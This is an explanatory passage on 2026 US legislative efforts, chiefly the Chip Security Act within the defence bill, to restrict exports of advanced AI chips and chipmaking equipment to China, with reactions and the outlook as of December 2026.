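By July 2026 senators were planning to put the Chip Security Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, names two other bills in the plan:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.
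- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports of all ASML's ArF immersion machines to China, closing the gap that Khan and Flynn had identified in 2020.

China's embassy in Washington objected to the plan and accused the United States of politicising trade. In the United States, R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argued that using the defence bill inhibits debate on the Chip Security Act. This concern is reasonable because the Act's effect depends so much on its details.

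By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Scott first supported the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it.

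The Chip Security Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, and negotiators were due to release the final text of the defence bill that month. If they keep the House committee's wording and the president signs the bill in December, exported chips will need a basic security mechanism by December 2027. The Commerce Department will decide whether that mechanism is a ping, an inspection or a signed statement.
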